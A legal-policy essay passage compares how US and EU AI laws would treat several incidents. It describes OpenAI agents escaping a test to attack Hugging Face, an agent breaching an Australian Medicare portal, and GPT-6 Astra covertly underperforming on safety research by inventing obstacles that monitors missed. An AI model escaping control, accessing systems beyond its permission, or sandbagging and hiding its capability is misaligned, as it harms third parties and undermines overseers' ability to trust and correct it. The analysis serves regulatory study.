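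European law distinguishes models by their stage of development. Under Article 2 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity before a model is placed on the market or put into service. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The definition of "general-purpose AI model" in the European Commission's *Article 3* also helps OpenAI, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

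These provisions protect the unreleased model much better than the released one. If OpenAI already offered the second model in the EU, testing it was not an activity "prior to" its release. MLex (2026) describes all the models as unreleased, so the exclusion would matter more on its account than on CBS News'. Before arguing about the law, a regulator would have to establish whether the second model had already been released.

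The exception for real-world testing fits an escape poorly, because such testing is defined as temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory to gather reliable data. OpenAI did not send its agents to Hugging Face to gather data. A regulator could more easily argue that the attack was not testing of any kind, so the exclusion stopped applying when the agents got out. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute took roughly this view, telling MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

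Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to clarify its interpretation and thinks the Act would need updating if the exclusion proves broad. The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident individually. This reading would bring unreleased models under the Act, but it fits the text poorly. The Act defines placing on the market as the first supply of a system or model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, and nobody outside OpenAI received the unreleased model. "Putting into service" includes a system supplied for a company's own use, but only if that use is in the Union.

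The three exclusions would treat an escape differently:

| | What the exclusion depends on | Does it still apply after an escape? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act | The purpose of the evaluation | Only for deception, and only if the developer was testing for it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Whether the testing is structured | Arguably, for every kind of incident |
| EU AI Act | Whether the model has reached the market | Arguably, for an unreleased model |

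Common sense gives two answers to whether an escaped agent is still being tested. A developer might say the test lasts until somebody ends the run, because the agent is still working on its assigned task and the developer is still recording the results. A victim would say the test ended when the agent left the test environment, because people outside it had not agreed to take part. Villagers could make the same objection if an army's practice shell landed in their village, though the army may call it part of an exercise.

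The purpose of the testing exclusion favours the victim. The exclusion is meant to keep developers from avoiding hard tests, so it has to cover the failures they set out to observe, but not damage to a third party's servers. Developers can learn how well their models hack without causing such damage.

A law could therefore end the exclusion as soon as an AI system acts on anything outside a written test plan. The AI Act already requires such plans for real-world testing, with a stated scope and duration. To stop a developer from writing "the internet" into its plan, the law should let the plan cover only computer systems that the developer owns or whose owners have agreed in writing. The exclusion would still apply to an agent that tried to get outside those systems and failed, but not to one that entered parts of the developer's own network that the plan did not mention, even if it never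 reached an outside company. Some developers would find this strict, since researchers often change a test while it is running, but updating a plan takes a few minutes.

### The European definition of a serious incident

If the AI Act applies, OpenAI's duty to report depends on whether the break-in was a "serious incident". The European Commission's text defines this as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four results:

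- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The break-in did not kill anyone, and Hugging Face recovered. The attack is most likely to meet the definition on fundamental rights grounds, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. The definition may apply if the agents obtained European users' personal data, but in July it was still unclear whether they had taken any customer or partner data. It is odd that an attack by 700 uncontrolled agents might be reportable only because they obtained European users' personal data.

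The result is more sensible under the EU's voluntary code. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", such as a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. That plainly describes the break-in. But the Act's four results don't include cybersecurity breaches, and under the code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict. A developer could argue that the code's deadline applies only if a breach causes one of the four results. The Commission could reply that the drafters would not have set a deadline for something they did not want reported. Adding serious cybersecurity breaches to Article 3 would resolve this dispute.

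The code also defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Companies do not have to report near misses separately, but they include data on them when they report a serious incident that seems connected to a pattern of near misses. A company that has had only near misses therefore does not have to report them.

### What authorities were told, and what they did

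Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. SB 53's reporting system apparently played no part. State attorneys general then turned to their general powers. Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August, and Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served one in September.

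Bonta sued on November 16. The complaint claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and that it broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety. Bonta's office says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Neither claim requires the state to show that the break-in fits any of the definitions in SB 53, a California law written for frontier AI. The state's largest case about a frontier AI incident relies instead on much older and more general rules.

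OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July. This defence has some merit, because much of what the public knows comes from the company's own disclosures, and a company that expects them to be cited in a complaint may disclose less next time. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions, so the disclosures may be incomplete.

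The complaint asks for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each of the two OpenAI entities would owe only $200,000. A court might instead count every misleading statement to every customer, which could produce a far larger sum. Either way, the request for an order changing how the company tests its models is more important. The case is still at the allegation stage, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

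The European Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies by September. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January. Anthropic is included because Claude attacked three organisations during testing. The report relies on unnamed sources, and a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

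Those sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory doesn't require a serious incident as the Act defines it, since a company can fail to assess a risk without anybody getting hurt. Its weak point is the research exclusion, which is strongest against complaints about how a company conducted its research. Under the voluntary code, companies should assess risks over a model's whole life, including development before release, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's reach.

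### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". According to International Business Times UK, California's complaint also alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites that month.

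SB 53 would not require a report, because no one was injured and there was no sign that the agent had deceived OpenAI. The FRONTIER Act probably would, though this case is less clear than the break-in at Hugging Face. An agent can enter a system it should have left alone and still stop as soon as it is told to. A brief intrusion may not qualify as "loss of control" if the phrase means that people could not stop the agent, but it probably does if the phrase includes any serious failure to direct the agent.

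The agent seems to have pursued a goal that nobody intended, and a health portal is arguably a "high-stakes context", which the Kill Switch Act gives as an example. Whether the bill covers the case then depends on whether OpenAI was conducting structured testing at the time, which the bill excludes. A company could describe almost any experimental run as structured to use this exclusion, which is another reason to require a written plan.

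The European definition would probably not apply either. Unlawful access to Australians' health records could be a serious violation of privacy, but the rights clause covers only obligations under EU law, and an Australian database would usually fall outside them.

The three-month delay points to a separate problem. Reports go to officials in California, Washington or Europe, and none of these rules requires the developer to notify the owner of the system its agent entered. California does require hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but a company cannot disclose a breach it has not noticed. A duty to notify the owner promptly would place little burden on the developer, and it would let the owner repair the weakness before somebody with worse intentions found it.

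### GPT-6 Astra's weaker work on safety research

OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 4, 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model had been doing worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16% in matched tasks presented as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Staff had seen Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, which the company's monitors mostly missed.

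Astra hid something from its developer, but no one was hurt and OpenAI could have switched it off at any time. The four sets of rules classify this case very differently.

For SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, only the deception clause comes close to being met. The model used a deceptive technique against OpenAI when it invented an obstacle, but the clause also requires that the model use deception to subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring". A regulator could argue that safety research produces the controls for future models, so weakening the research weakens the controls. That argument strains the clause's wording, and the regulator would still have to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe from a gap of six percentage points.

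Under the evaluation exclusion, Astra's behaviour in the matched tasks does not count as an incident, because OpenAI designed those tasks to reveal it, but the same behaviour in ordinary research does count. The law does not exclude the results of an evaluation as evidence, so the regulator could still use the figures to assess the ordinary work. Without that distinction, the regulator could not use a developer's most careful measurements.

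The Kill Switch Act easily covers this case. Covered incidents include concealing "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring mechanism, and a model that hid from OpenAI's monitors that it could do better work was concealing a capability. OpenAI sells access to Astra, and ordinary research is not structured testing. The company would have to report the incident, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any proportionate action, in theory up to a shutdown. A report seems right, because weak safety research could make later models more dangerous and other developers would want to check for the same fault, but a shutdown would be far out of proportion.

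Even reporting is difficult in practice, because the gap is an average over many tasks and a single poor result might only mean that the task was hard. The bill's reporting period begins when the company becomes aware of an incident, but OpenAI could reasonably say that it had no incident to report until it had run the comparison. A law that covers this kind of behaviour should start the period when the developer finds a pattern.

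In the EU, the case is not a serious incident, because it led to none of the four harms. Companies must still consider the behaviour when assessing risk, because the code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms, or otherwise undermines oversight. The research exclusion would not help OpenAI much, because Astra was already on the market and, according to a recital to the AI Act reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, AI systems used to carry out research generally remain subject to the Act. The EU result is probably the best of the four, since an assessment suits a slow and uncertain problem better than an emergency report does.

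### The strike at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

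The AI's part in the strike is disputed, and any legal result depends on what that part was. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

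The deaths exceed SB 53's figure, but the case doesn't clearly meet any of the law's alternative conditions. The weapon was conventional, no system had evaded anyone's control, and the condition covering unsupervised crimes requires that there be "no meaningful human oversight". Only this last requirement is open to serious argument. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. If a single officer had approved them all, it would be hard to call the oversight meaningful. However, several teams can work at once, and staff may have reviewed many of the targets beforehand, so the average doesn't establish whether oversight was meaningful. An investigator would need to know how long somebody spent on this target and what they saw.

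Even if the oversight was inadequate, the exclusion for lawful federal activity in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act might apply. Whether the strike was lawful depends partly on the precautions commanders took, so a civilian regulator would have to wait for the Pentagon's account.

The Kill Switch Act excludes personal, academic and non-commercial use, but not military or government use. The number of deaths is far above the threshold in its casualty clause, and if the software recommended the school because its information was out of date, nobody intended it to do so. It would be harder to show that the AI "causes" the deaths, since people chose and approved the target. If a court accepted that the AI was a cause, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a supplier to suspend a system that the armed forces were using in a war. The drafters probably did not consider this case, and the bill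 should explicitly allow or rule out such an order.

The EU AI Act does not cover Maven because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. INNOQ's *Article 2* lists this among the Act's main exclusions. The strike's location in Iran is a separate obstacle. Without these obstacles, the Act's definition of a serious incident might have covered more than any American text. In draft guidance on high-risk systems, the Commission considers an indirect link between a system and the harm to be enough. Latham & Watkins cite the Commission's example of an incorrect medical analysis that injures a patient only after a doctor acts on it. A faulty target recommendation would likewise cause harm only after an officer approved it.

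SB 53 treats human oversight as a reason to exclude an event, while the Commission's approach allows for the possibility that a person approves a harmful mistake because a machine suggested it. If over-reliance on AI contributed to what went wrong at Minab, a person's signed approval is weak evidence that they were in control. Drafters of civilian laws can use this comparison even if they exempt armed forces.

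### An obedient model and a weapon

The last case is hypothetical. A user with some scientific training is trying to make a chemical weapon and gets stuck. A publicly available model, whose safeguards have failed, solves the problem. Three weeks later the user attacks a railway station, killing 30 people and seriously injuring 45. The model followed the user's instructions throughout, and its developer could have cut off access at any time.

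After the attack, most of the definitions apply. The 75 casualties exceed SB 53's threshold, and the model's help was material. The FRONTIER Act's definition also applies if that help was not publicly available. The EU definition applies because the model indirectly led to deaths. It is doubtful whether the Kill Switch Act applies, because it covers only unintended conduct.

Now suppose that the developer finds the conversation one week before the attack. None of the four sets of rules requires an incident report. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, but no harm has occurred yet. California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger does not apply either, because it covers only an event that is already a critical safety incident. The Kill Switch Act does not apply because the model has neither resisted nor concealed anything. Under the European rules,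 the conversation is at most a near miss.

Many developers would call the police anyway, and some other law might oblige them to. But of the five cases, this is the one where a report to the authorities could most plausibly have saved lives, and it is the only one for which every answer in the table is no. Commerce could restrict the model under the FRONTIER Act if it learned of the danger, but the developer would have no duty to tell Commerce.

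Requiring the developer to report when it reasonably believes the model has given a user such help would fill the gap. The main objection is privacy, because the developer would be reporting a customer's conversation, and some of the customers would be students or novelists. The duty could therefore apply only when the help is substantial and there are signs that the user means to build the weapon. Some reports would still be mistaken, so officials would have to treat all reports as leads to check, not as accusations.
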